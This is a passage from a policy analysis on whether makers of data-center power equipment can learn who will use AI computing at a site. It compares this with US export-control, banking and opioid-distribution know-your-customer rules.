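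Baudouin makes engines, which another company has to build into complete generators. Hunterbrook identified only two companies that do this for American data centers, Generac and IGSA Power, a smaller manufacturer from Mexico. When a reporter called IGSA's Texas office, a representative recognized Crusoe's name, mentioned an order of generators and referred to "Abilene DC3, DC4, DC8." Another employee directed the reporter to a company called Network Environments. Hunterbrook concluded that IGSA may be supplying some of the 28 generators, possibly through an intermediary.

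The evidence for this is a few telephone calls. Hunterbrook had a reason to present Generac as the natural supplier, because its affiliated investment fund had bet that Generac's shares would rise. But the calls to IGSA count against that bet, so Hunterbrook probably did not exaggerate them.

If Hunterbrook is right, each company along the chain could have had a different answer to the question of whom the generators were for.

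| Company | What its file might contain |
|---|---|
| Baudouin | IGSA, as the buyer of some engines |
| IGSA | An intermediary or Crusoe as buyer, and building numbers in Abilene |
| Intermediary, if there was one | Crusoe or one of its project companies |
| Crusoe | Oracle, as the tenant |
| Oracle | OpenAI, as the customer for the computing |

IGSA would have known the purpose and the site from the building names alone, since "DC" usually stands for data center. It had no obvious need to know about Oracle, let alone OpenAI.

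The buyers in the other two purchases are harder to identify. Hunterbrook's drone footage of the campus showed gas turbines from GE Vernova and Caterpillar, but not who ordered them. Crusoe is the most likely buyer, because it is developing the site and Hunterbrook attributes the air permit to it. Lancium, Crusoe or one of their contractors may have bought the substation equipment. If Lancium bought the main transformers, the manufacturer sold them to a land and power developer, with Crusoe and Oracle between that developer and OpenAI.

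Any of these suppliers could have learned about OpenAI from the news. The partners announced Stargate in January 2025 and planned to start in Texas, so a manufacturer shipping to a very large campus in Abilene after that date could soon have worked out who would use it. The Abilene case is therefore a poor guide to what a supplier would know about a site whose user wanted to avoid publicity.

Hunterbrook also worked in the opposite direction from a know-your-customer check. It began with a known site, found the generator makes listed in its permit, then looked for the seller. An official with the power to demand to see IGSA's order could do the same more quickly. But the method needs a site that someone has already noticed, preferably one with a permit.

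### What an ordinary sale reveals

No one appears to have surveyed what makers of power equipment keep in their customer files. The account below is an inference from how engineers specify, ship and start up the equipment, with evidence from the two Texas projects where it exists.

To quote for a transformer, a manufacturer needs the capacity, the voltages on either side and site conditions such as altitude and temperature. These could be the same for a paper mill as for a data center. Suppliers of turbines, batteries and backup power need to know more, because their equipment has to respond when demand changes. They ask for a load profile, which describes how much power the site will draw and how quickly the draw can rise or fall. An AI training cluster can have a distinctive profile, since thousands of chips may start and stop work together. Boland told Argus Media that batteries at Kilby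 would absorb fluctuations in the data center's demand, so whoever designed that system presumably knew what kind of load it was for.

Electrical drawings usually reveal more. A single-line diagram shows how power gets from the grid or the turbines to each part of a site. An engineer who saw rows of battery-backed power supplies and dozens of backup generators would recognize a data center. The project and its owner are normally named in the corner of the drawing, although the project name may be a code name and the owner a project company. But a manufacturer that sells one standard component may never receive the full diagram.

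A manufacturer wants to be sure that a buyer can pay before it commits a factory slot. A new project company has no payment history, so the manufacturer may ask for a large deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company. These identify the owner and its bank, but rarely the tenant if the owner is rich enough. Chevron had a market value of about $370 billion when Microsoft signed up, so a credit department would not have needed Microsoft's name. A small developer might have to show a signed lease to prove that it can pay, so the supplier may learn most about the user when the buyer is financially weak.

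An air permit for a power plant ties particular turbines to a site, and the manufacturer commonly supplies the emissions data. For Kilby, the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, a one-page form from the Texas environmental regulator (TCEQ), names Energy Forge One and the location near Pecos. It lists the expected emissions of each pollutant but does not mention Chevron, Microsoft or a data center. A supplier with only that page would know the site but not what the power was for.

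The delivery address is the most reliable information a supplier has on file for a large transformer or turbine. It is less reliable for a generator or switchgear cabinet, because a contractor can have these sent to a yard and move them later.

Finally, the manufacturer's engineers often visit the site to assemble, test and start up the equipment (commissioning), and they talk to the people working there. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps data center developers communicate with residents, on the secrecy around such projects: "All the workers working out there tell the whole town." But engineers may commission a substation many months before the tenant's chips arrive, and a field engineer who does hear the tenant's name has no particular reason to enter it in the sales record. A rule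 that covered what a company "knows" would have to specify whether that includes what its engineers heard in casual conversation.

| What the supplier knows | Documents that support it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| It is for a data center | Load profile, electrical drawings, some reservation agreements | They may not distinguish AI from other computing, and sellers of standard parts may not receive them |
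| It is for this site | Delivery address, foundation drawings, permits, commissioning reports | Most arrive long after the reservation, and the buyer can still redirect the equipment |
| It is for this user | Lease, power purchase agreement, guarantee from the tenant, or an order from the user itself | The supplier usually has no right to see the first two, and the named company may rent its computers to others |

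Manufacturers already record the purpose of some sales for their own reasons. In May 2025, GE Vernova had slot reservations for 21 gigawatts of turbines and described about a third of them as "aligned" with data centers, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says*. To work out that share, it must have asked customers what the turbines were for, or guessed. It did this at the reservation stage, when some of those customers had no site.

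Turbine makers also have a commercial reason to ask about the user. When turbines are scarce, a manufacturer would rather give a slot to a project that will go ahead. Gustavson told Blum that after the Microsoft deal "everyone wants to talk to us," including the turbine makers, because Chevron had shown it could put together a whole project, "including, importantly, a customer." In July he told investors that the deal had strengthened Chevron's position when it discussed places in the manufacturers' queues, according to Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He was promoting his own company both times, but the incentive is plausible. A regulator who required turbine makers to ask about tenants would be requiring them to collect information their sales staff already want. A dealer selling standard generators is unlikely to want it, because the dealer loses nothing if the project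 fails after payment.

### Project companies, code names and orders that move

The user can be missing from a supplier's records even if nobody meant to hide it. The most common reason is probably that the buyer is a project company. A developer uses one to keep a project's debts and liabilities separate from its other business, and lenders like to have all of a project's assets in one place. The order book then shows a name like Energy Forge One where a reader might have expected Chevron.

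A supplier can usually identify a buyer's parent company through an ownership check, an inquiry into who owns or controls the buyer, though even a careful check may fail. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants and their owners, lists Energy Forge One as its own parent. Chevron's press release describes the company as a wholly owned Chevron subsidiary, so one more document would have identified the parent. But Microsoft is only a customer of Energy Forge One, so to find Microsoft a supplier needs an end-use check, an inquiry into whom the company is buying for.

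Code names keep a tenant's name off drawings and crates, but suppliers can often guess a project's purpose from them. Chevron named Kilby after Jack Kilby, the Texas Instruments engineer who invented the microchip, and a supplier who knew that would have had a good clue. "Longhorn" suggests Texas but not what the project is for.

With stock orders, the manufacturer has no end user to record. A dealer may buy generators for its warehouse and sell them months later, after the manufacturer has closed its file on the order. Framework orders, like Atlas Energy Solutions' agreement with Caterpillar, present a similar problem until the buyer names a delivery site. When the buyer leases out data center space, whoever will run the computers is a further step removed from the manufacturer, since the building may have many tenants. Generac's chief executive told analysts that such companies and other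 developers had placed nearly all the orders behind its $400 million data center backlog, according to Hunterbrook. Generac can name those buyers but may not be able to name their tenants.

Early reservations are a harder case, because the buyer may not know who will run the computers either. By Chevron's count in July 2026, companies had announced more than 100 power projects for American data centers, but only 10 had signed long-term agreements to sell the power. Chevron wants investors to think its own deal is rare, but its figures would have to be very wrong for most of these projects to have had a user to report.

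Equipment's destination can also change after the supplier records it. Chevron told Texas that five of its seven turbines would go to Kilby, implying that the other two would go elsewhere. Within months, it planned to use all seven there. Global Energy Monitor's list, which draws on permit documents, still shows five large turbines and 41 small ones, while the July plan has seven large and 12 small. If GE Vernova had reported each turbine's destination at the end of 2025, two of the seven entries would probably have been out of date by the following summer.

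Tenants can also change after delivery. Microsoft has signed for 20 years at Kilby, which is long by industry standards, but a large transformer can last 30 or 40. A data center lease may end, or the tenant may sublet, and a new tenant can move in without buying any power equipment. The manufacturer might hear of the change through a service contract, if it has one. Otherwise, it will know only who the user was when the record was made.

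### Confidentiality agreements

Sometimes people withhold the user's name deliberately. Data center companies commonly ask others to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the ones that have angered the public are with local governments. Saxena cites a Gulf States Newsroom investigation that found dozens of elected officials in Louisiana had signed such agreements for large projects, including data centers for Amazon and Meta. Residents may then learn about a project only after officials have negotiated its tax breaks.

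Three large companies pledged in 2026 to stop using these agreements with local governments. Microsoft did so in March, after five communities in Wisconsin had signed them for possible data center projects. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI made the same pledge in the week of the November midterm elections, but kept narrow protections for confidential business information.

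The pledges cover agreements between these companies and public officials but, Saxena points out, not always those that partners or contractors sign. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements between OpenAI's partners and a state economic development agency. At a site like Abilene, where OpenAI is several contracts away from the land, a promise about OpenAI's own agreements might change very little.

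The pledges, as Saxena describes them, also include nothing about suppliers. A transformer maker that has promised Microsoft or its contractor to keep a project secret is in the same position as it was before March.

Developers have ordinary reasons for wanting secrecy. McDonald explained that a developer often approaches a town while still comparing sites, and does not want rival towns to know which properties it is considering. It also wants to protect the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans, some of which may contain trade secrets. This case is reasonable, though McDonald's firm works for developers and she was bound to present it sympathetically. A landowner who learned that Microsoft was interested would raise the price. If a turbine order named a hyperscaler, its competitors would learn how much capacity it will have and when, which would matter if hyperscalers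 really are in an arms race, as Wirth put it.

This is commercial secrecy, which means keeping true information from competitors, neighbors or the press. Concealment means keeping information from an authority entitled to it, or giving the seller a false account. Chevron's conduct at Kilby was commercial secrecy. Chevron announced that the project had an end user it would not name, its project company applied for permits under its real name, and Microsoft's role was public within five months.

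A salesperson may find it hard to tell the two apart, since both can involve an unfamiliar LLC, a code name and a refusal to discuss the tenant. If a regulator treated each of these as a red flag, meaning a fact that obliges the seller to ask more questions, nearly every large data center would raise several. Contradictions would be better evidence. A supplier has reason to investigate if a buyer says that a site is a paper mill but the drawings include 60 backup generators. It also has reason to investigate if the buyer still refuses to name the tenant after the lease is signed and the supplier has offered to keep the name confidential, although the buyer may have an innocent reason, such as a contract that forbids disclosure.

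That contract could seriously weaken a know-your-customer duty. A confidentiality agreement between the developer and its tenant may forbid the developer to answer the manufacturer's questions, which can keep the manufacturer from learning who will run the computers. An agreement between the manufacturer and its customer only limits whom the manufacturer can tell. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, but a law that required the manufacturer to ask would not necessarily require the developer to answer. If it didn't, the developer could answer only by breaking its promise to the tenant or getting the tenant's permission.

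## How far does existing law make a seller look past the buyer?

American law often requires a company to find out who owns its customer, but seldom whom the customer is buying for. The second question matters more for power equipment, because the laboratory in the invented example need not own a share in Marlow, Site 12 LLC or any other company between it and the seller.

This imbalance probably exists because ownership is easier to check than use. Documents show current ownership, so a rule can set a percentage and a compliance department can verify it. A transformer's use comes after the sale, and the buyer may change it or, as with Chevron's turbines, not know it yet. Rules about use therefore tend to depend on what the seller knows.

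### The parties to an export sale

Export controls probably make a seller look further past the buyer than any other American rules on selling goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods leaving the United States and many later resales abroad.

Suppose the transformer comes from a factory in Mississippi, but Marlow is a Malaysian contractor and the site is in Malaysia. BIS defines the purchaser as the person abroad who agrees to buy an item for delivery to the ultimate consignee. The other definitions below paraphrase the Code of Federal Regulations' *General instructions for license applications* (2011).

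| Party | Definition | Who it is in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | The person abroad who makes the deal to buy | Marlow |
| Intermediate consignee | An agent that takes possession in order to get the goods to the ultimate consignee | A forwarding agent at the port |
| Ultimate consignee | The principal party abroad that receives the goods | Marlow or the utility |
| End user | The person abroad that receives the goods and ultimately uses them | The utility |

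Neither the laboratory nor the cloud company is in the table. They will use electricity that has passed through the transformer, but they will never receive the transformer itself, so they don't fit the definition of an end user.

This matters because of the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a US license to receive American goods. For many of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the regulations, including ordinary transformers. But it applies when the listed company is one of the parties in the table. If a listed laboratory rented every computer at the Malaysian site, then on a plain reading the transformer sale would still have no listed party. BIS might argue that the laboratory was in effect the transformer's user, but it would have to account for the word "receives."

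The routine paperwork requires even less. Exporters' electronic filing for a shipment has an entry for the ultimate consignee but none for the purchaser or end user, according to Shipping Solutions, which sells export software. License applications usually require all three, but an ordinary transformer bound for Malaysia would probably not need a license. Even when an export does need one, eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires a signed statement from those two parties only for certain major defense equipment, unless the destination is China.

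A foreign buyer can also refuse to tell an American seller who its customers are. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) considers a foreign distributor that does this for competitive reasons. The bureau says that asking for the names shows due diligence, but that the seller has no guarantee of an answer. Marlow would be in a similar position if its contract with the developer were confidential.

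### What counts as knowing

Many export rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The definition, as quoted in a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts and, according to the version that BIS quoted in a 2004 notice, from willful avoidance of facts.

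According to the NYU post, the high-probability standard in export law dates to 1996. American anti-bribery law has had the same standard since 1988, and authorities use it against companies that pay bribes through agents. Under both laws, a company can't use a middleman as an excuse for not knowing what it plainly suspected.

Suppose a switchgear maker receives an order for an "industrial facility," but the drawings are plainly those of a data center. The maker is surely aware of a high probability that the site is a data center, but the drawings don't make it highly probable that any particular laboratory will rent the computers. The standard is therefore more useful for establishing what the equipment is for than who will use it. It would achieve nothing for an early reservation like Engine No. 1's, made before there is a user to know about.

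BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, explains how a seller should apply the standard. The seller first looks for red flags in the information it already has, such as an order that doesn't match the purchaser's needs or equipment configured for a voltage that is wrong for the stated destination.

A seller has no general duty to verify a buyer's statements. If there are no red flags, it may rely on them and repeat them in official documents. A transformer maker could accept an established contractor's statement that the equipment is "for a utility substation" if the payment terms are normal and the delivery address is plausible. The statement would be true, and the maker would have no reason to ask what the substation would serve.

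If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the country of final destination, then reassess all the information it has. If the buyer's explanation holds up, the sale can go ahead. If it doesn't, the seller should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, for example in a license application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

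A seller can't avoid liability by keeping itself uninformed. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the actual use of a product, and it usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so it would matter if a commissioning engineer heard the tenant's name on site. BIS expects companies to have procedures for passing such information to senior staff.

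A know-your-customer rule for power equipment suppliers could borrow these steps almost unchanged, but it would have to specify what sellers should look for, such as a large computing site that its owner has failed to declare. Export red flags are signs that a customer may be planning an unlawful diversion. Building an AI data center in Texas is lawful, so a transformer order for one is not a sign of anything unlawful, even if the buyer is secretive. Unless the rule defined the concern, salespeople would collect tenants' names with no way to tell which ones mattered.

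Some of the existing red flags would also need to be narrower. One BIS red flag is a customer with little or no business background, which describes almost every new project company. Another is a customer who declines routine installation, but a developer may decline it because its own contractor will install the equipment.

The flag that fits best covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, when the supplier ordinarily customizes the item for the end user or installs it. BIS's example is chip-making equipment bound for a distributor that has no factory and so, BIS reasons, could never be the end user. Much of this applies here too, since manufacturers build large transformers to order and Marlow has no use for one of its own. But BIS mainly has chips and chip-making machines in mind. Marlow could also clear the flag by naming the utility, because the flag is about who will own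 or use the transformer.

### Chip sellers already have to think about power

BIS has asked much more of companies that sell AI chips. In May 2025, after finding that buyers were diverting chips to China, it published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists 11 new red flags and seven checks for sellers to make.

One of the flags is that a data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the infrastructure to run the chips, such as power, cooling capacity and physical space. BIS advises sellers to get this affirmation in writing. It describes a site visit as best practice, with an independent auditor as the alternative. Data centers with the infrastructure for more than 10 megawatts of these servers deserve extra scrutiny. An AI site's orders for power equipment also begin to look unusual at roughly that size.

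So a chip seller has reason to ask whether a site has transformers, but a transformer seller has no similar reason to ask about chips. The chip guidance may still make equipment records more useful. A developer that has to convince a chip seller that its site is real could show its transformer contract or utility agreement. An investigator could later compare those papers with the transformer manufacturer's records.

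The guidance also covers parties beyond the immediate buyer. If the customer isn't the end user, the seller should get the known end user's name and address, and the address where the chips will be installed. A customer that resells chips should name the next customer. A cloud company should be able to affirm that the users of its service are not headquartered in China. These are end-use checks, and the last would apply to the laboratory in the invented example, although it covers only where the laboratory is based.

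Several of the checks also cover domestic customers. For example, BIS tells sellers to seek a certification of the end user and end use before doing business with any customer. An export agency can therefore ask for an end-use check on a sale within the United States when it fears that the goods will later leave the country. But the guidance is mostly a list of things companies "should" do. A seller that ignored it would not automatically break the law, though it would find it harder to argue later that it had known nothing.

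One part of the guidance might affect a power equipment supplier. BIS warns Americans against providing support, or performing any contract or service, that they know may assist AI training for companies based in China and certain other countries. They may need a license if they also know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American engineer who commissions a power transformer at a foreign data center is performing a service that the training depends on. BIS has not said that the warning covers such work, and the engineer would have to know a great deal about the tenant for it to apply.

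### Ownership rules are stricter

BIS often applies a tougher standard to questions about who owns the customer. Since November 2023, a company has needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China ("restricted countries" in the rest of this section). The rule would cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

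Exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued that January. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The requirement originally depended on the exporter's knowledge. But the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to a section of the regulations where liability is strict, and BIS said it would enforce that part there. An exporter of those chips could therefore break the law without knowing that its customer had a Chinese parent.

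The sensible response is to trace every customer's owners, as CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises exporters to do wherever the customers operate. The requirement covers only advanced computing items, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

The Affiliates Rule is broader. Without it, a company on the Entity List could buy American goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that from September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50% or more. Direct and indirect ownership both count, and the stakes of several listed parties are added together. If one listed company owned 30% of a Malaysian developer and another owned 25%, the developer would face restrictions. The rule also counts owners on a list of military end users and owners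 under certain Treasury sanctions.

The Treasury also has a 50% rule, for companies owned by people under sanctions. Baker McKenzie says BIS's rule is broader because a company with several listed owners is subject to the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths. The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of early December 2026, the rule will return on January 11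 unless BIS acts again.

A transformer maker can't ignore the rule in the meantime, because the law on the day of export applies, and a transformer ordered now may not ship until 2029.

The rule would also add an unusually firm duty to the list of red flags. A seller that knows a foreign party to the sale has a listed owner must work out what percentage that owner holds. If it can't, it must get a license where one would be required, unless an exception applies. No comparable duty requires the seller to work out what share of a data center's computing a listed company will rent. A listed laboratory would therefore bring the transformer sale under restrictions by owning half of the Malaysian developer, but not by renting the entire site.

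### A new rule looks at who uses the chips

In November 2026, BIS began to close this gap for chips. It had held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

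BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires an exporter to get a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing to a company from a restricted country. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. These would draw between 0.8 and 1 megawatt, according to estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten and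 by Scher and Thiergart.

That is far too small for a site's power equipment to look unusual, so transformer makers' records would not help BIS find data centers near the threshold. They might help it find much larger ones.

The rule also covers tenants who arrive later. If a data center begins serving a company from a restricted country above the threshold, it then needs a license, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Centers already doing so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions." The duty passes to the company that can see a change in tenants, which a transformer maker usually cannot.

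This is the nearest thing in American export law to the check that power equipment would need, because it covers the users of the chips as well as the buyer. But whether it applies depends mainly on where those users or their parent companies have their headquarters. What they compute matters only for an exemption covering commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers. A laboratory based in California could train any model it liked at the Malaysian site without triggering the control. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

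### What a bank has to know

The phrase "know your customer" comes from finance, and people who propose such duties for AI often have banks in mind. A bank's duty is largely to check who owns its customer.

Under a 2016 rule from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bank that takes on a company as a customer must generally identify every individual who owns 25% or more of it. The bank must also identify one person who controls the company, such as the chief executive. If five investors each owned 20% of Site 12 LLC, the bank would have to identify only the controlling person. Someone who owns half of a firm that owns 40% of Site 12 LLC has an indirect stake of 20%, which is also below the threshold.

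Banks also have to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, so that they can recognize unusual transactions and report suspicious ones. This is a modest kind of end-use check. A bank would want to know that Site 12 LLC develops data centers and receives rent. It might well learn the tenant's name, because it can see whose account the rent comes from. But it would have no general duty to find out who was renting the tenant's computers.

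The question of whether a seller must look into its customers' customers comes up most often in correspondent banking, where one bank holds an account for another. US regulators said in 2016 that banks generally have no duty to investigate a foreign bank's individual customers. But for certain higher-risk foreign banks, an American bank must find out whether other foreign banks are using the account through its customer, and take reasonable steps to identify them. A similar rule for transformers, based on the buyer's risk, might exempt orders from an established utility and require sellers to ask more questions about an unknown developer.

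A supplier that copied the bank rules would have a good record of who owned Site 12 LLC and perhaps a note that it built data centers. It would have to collect the ownership information itself. The United States had planned a national register of companies' owners, but ordinary sellers would not have had access to it, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States.

### The proposal for cloud companies

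The cloud company in the invented example is much closer to the laboratory than the transformer maker is. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the individuals behind them. The proposal uses the same 25% ownership threshold as the bank rule, along with a test of substantial control. Providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks.

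The proposal also includes an end-use check. A provider would have to report to the Commerce Department if it knew a foreign person was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This requirement addresses computing more directly than anything in the bank rules or the Affiliates Rule.

BIS does not appear to have made the proposal final, so American cloud companies have no general duty of this kind. The 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked, called for the AI training report. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. The separate November 2026 rule on remote access makes some data centers investigate their customers because they might need a license, but it does not create a standard identification program for every foreign customer of an American cloud company.

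Even a final version would leave out much of what an AI regulator might want. An American laboratory that rented computers from an American cloud company would not be a foreign customer, so nobody would have to verify or report it.

### One transformer sold in Texas and one sold to Malaysia

Suppose first that the manufacturer sells the 100 MVA transformer to Marlow for the site in Texas. The definitions of purchaser, consignee and end user don't apply, because they all refer to people abroad and the transformer doesn't leave the country. No general federal rule requires the manufacturer to ask what the transformer is for.

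The manufacturer does have to avoid doing business with anyone under US sanctions, or with a company in which such people own half or more. The Treasury doesn't prescribe how to check, but it can penalize a seller that made an honest mistake, so a careful manufacturer screens Marlow and its main owners.

A seller of goods must also report cash payments of more than $10,000 and identify on the form anyone on whose behalf the buyer was acting. A power equipment rule would need the same information, and this law already applies to ordinary domestic sales. But it doesn't cover sales of large transformers in practice, because buyers don't pay for them in banknotes and a bank transfer doesn't count as cash.

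Export law can still matter if the transformer might go abroad. A seller may not go ahead with a sale if it knows that an export violation is about to occur, and BIS lists a buyer's evasiveness about whether a product is for domestic use as a red flag. The specification could also reveal a plan to export. The American grid runs at 60 hertz and Malaysia's at 50, so a manufacturer should ask questions if Marlow orders a 50-hertz transformer for Texas. If Marlow openly buys the transformer in the United States and ships it abroad itself, Marlow will normally be the exporter and have most of the export duties.

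Suppose the manufacturer exports the transformer to the Malaysian Marlow. The manufacturer must work out whether a transformer needs a license for Malaysia, which it probably doesn't. It must also identify the purchaser, consignees and end user and check them against the Entity List and the sanctions lists. If the Affiliates Rule returns, it will also have to consider who owns them. It must not ship if it knows of a forbidden end use, such as a weapons program. Unless there is a red flag, it may take Marlow's word on all of this.

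| What the seller might ask | Sale in Texas | Export to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Is the buyer, or an owner of half of it, under sanctions? | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice |
| Who will receive and use the transformer? | No | Yes, but it can usually rely on the buyer's answer |
| Do companies on the Entity List own half of the buyer or end user? | No | Only if the Affiliates Rule returns |
| What will the transformer power? | No, unless something suggests an unlawful export | Only if there is a red flag |
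| Who will lease the data center or rent its computers? | No | Only if a red flag points to them |

The chips at the Malaysian site would get far more attention than the transformer. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a license to send them to Malaysia unless the recipient is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, in which case the exporter has to report certain information. BIS would therefore probably learn about a lawful site from the chip seller. The transformer maker's records would be more useful if the chips had been smuggled in, but the maker of an ordinary transformer would have had no duty to ask about chips.

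Suppose the manufacturer asks about the tenant anyway, and Marlow replies that its contract is confidential. Reluctance to discuss the end use is the first red flag on BIS's list, so the manufacturer would have to look into it. Marlow must not lie. Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an older copy of the regulations, contains a ban on misleading BIS in connection with an export document, even indirectly through another person. But the ban does not require Marlow to name the tenant. If Marlow can show that the utility will own the transformer and that it has promised confidentiality, and nothing else about the order is odd, the manufacturer could probably treat the red flag as explained and ship.

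## Have other industries made sellers look through middlemen?

In the Texas and Malaysia examples, the transformer maker could usually take Marlow's word and ship. American authorities have expected more of companies that sell opioid painkillers, synthetic DNA, firearms and AI chips. In all four trades, the seller can be dealing with a middleman instead of the person the authorities care about.

| Goods | Seller | Middleman | Whom the authorities want to identify |
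|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid painkillers | Manufacturer | Distributor | Pharmacies and clinics that feed the illegal market |
| Synthetic DNA | Company that makes DNA to order | Reseller, or a scientist who passes DNA on | Whoever ends up using it |
| Firearms | Licensed dealer | Someone who buys a gun for another person | The gun's intended owner |
| AI chips | Chip and server companies | Front company or straw purchaser | The user abroad |

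Nobody seems to have applied these cases to power equipment, so any comparison with transformers and turbines is an inference.

### Opioids: a refund claim that named the pharmacy

Mallinckrodt, one of the largest makers of generic oxycodone, sold the drug to distributors, which supplied pharmacies and pain clinics. In July 2017 it agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $35 million to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). According to DEA's *Mallinckrodt Agrees To Pay $35 Million Settlement* (2017), the distributors supplied an increasingly excessive quantity of its pills between 2008 and 2011.

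Mallinckrodt could see many of these sales because of the way it gave discounts. Suppose a distributor pays $100 for a bottle of pills and sells it to a pharmacy for $80. The distributor then claims the $20 difference from the manufacturer, which is called a chargeback. *DEA Announces "Groundbreaking" Guidance that is Inconsistent with the Settlement* (Gilbert, 2017) explains that the distributor supports its claim by identifying the product, the quantity and the pharmacy. Distributors therefore had a financial reason to tell Mallinckrodt who their customers were.

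Mallinckrodt promised in its *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement* with DEA to tell the agency whenever it concluded, from chargebacks or other information, that a pharmacy or other downstream buyer posed a risk of diversion to the illegal market. Each report would give the buyer's name, address and DEA registration number, with the dates and doses, as far as Mallinckrodt knew them. DEA described the change as going beyond "know your customer" to "know your customer's customer." The agreement ran for three years.

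For a transformer maker that sells to Marlow, the customer's customer is Site 12 LLC or the utility. The settlement is therefore a close precedent for looking one step past a contractor, though a weaker one than DEA's announcement suggested. DEA said Mallinckrodt would have to report suspicious sales by its distributors, but Gilbert pointed out that the agreement required it to report pharmacies that raised concerns, not individual orders. A manufacturer can judge a pharmacy from months of data, whereas judging each order would mean second-guessing a distributor that knows the pharmacy better.

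The legal basis was also weak. Ropes & Gray (2017), the law firm that negotiated the settlement, called it the Justice Department's first attempt to make a manufacturer liable for failing to monitor sales between distributors and retailers, and said the regulatory support was uncertain. Gilbert found nothing in the regulation, whose wording had not changed since 1971, that required a manufacturer to review orders between two other companies. Both had professional reasons to prefer a narrow duty, and Gilbert also represented Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor that was fighting DEA in court. But they were right that DEA had announced a new duty through a settlement with one company instead of making a rule for all manufacturers. DEA could at least threaten Mallinckrodt's registration to handle controlled drugs. No agency has similar power over transformer makers, so a comparable duty for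 them would almost certainly need new legislation.

Chargeback data also has limits. DEA and Mallinckrodt acknowledged in their agreement that the data arrives only after the distributor has delivered the drugs. Gilbert adds that a manufacturer sees only its own products. If a pharmacy switches from a competitor's oxycodone to Mallinckrodt's, its purchases seem to jump even though it is buying no more of the drug. A transformer maker may instead underestimate how much a developer is buying, because a modest order may be one of ten that the developer has placed with different factories.

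It isn't clear how much diversion the chargeback reports prevented, but there is some evidence that they harmed pharmacies. Youssef's *Cut Off Without Warning* describes pharmacies whose wholesalers suddenly refused to sell them controlled drugs because Mallinckrodt had stopped processing chargebacks on their accounts. He says a drug shortage, a seasonal spike or a new doctor sending more patients can be enough to cause this, and that some wholesalers would explain only that the pharmacy was "on a list." Youssef's law firm sells help to these pharmacies, so his account is poor evidence of how often Mallinckrodt makes mistakes.

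Mallinckrodt's 2017 agreement suggests that a duty to report can turn into a practice of refusing to sell. Youssef writes that the company agreed to stop shipping to unusual pharmacies, but the chargeback clause requires only reports. A mistaken refusal could greatly harm a developer, who would have to join another manufacturer's queue.

### Masters: a distributor that had the data and ignored it

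A distributor deals with pharmacies directly, so it is better placed than the manufacturer to spot a bad one. Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor, repeatedly failed to use that advantage. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), Judge Pillard sets out a distributor's two duties. It must report suspicious orders to the DEA. It must then either refuse to ship the order or investigate it, and it may ship only if it finds that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

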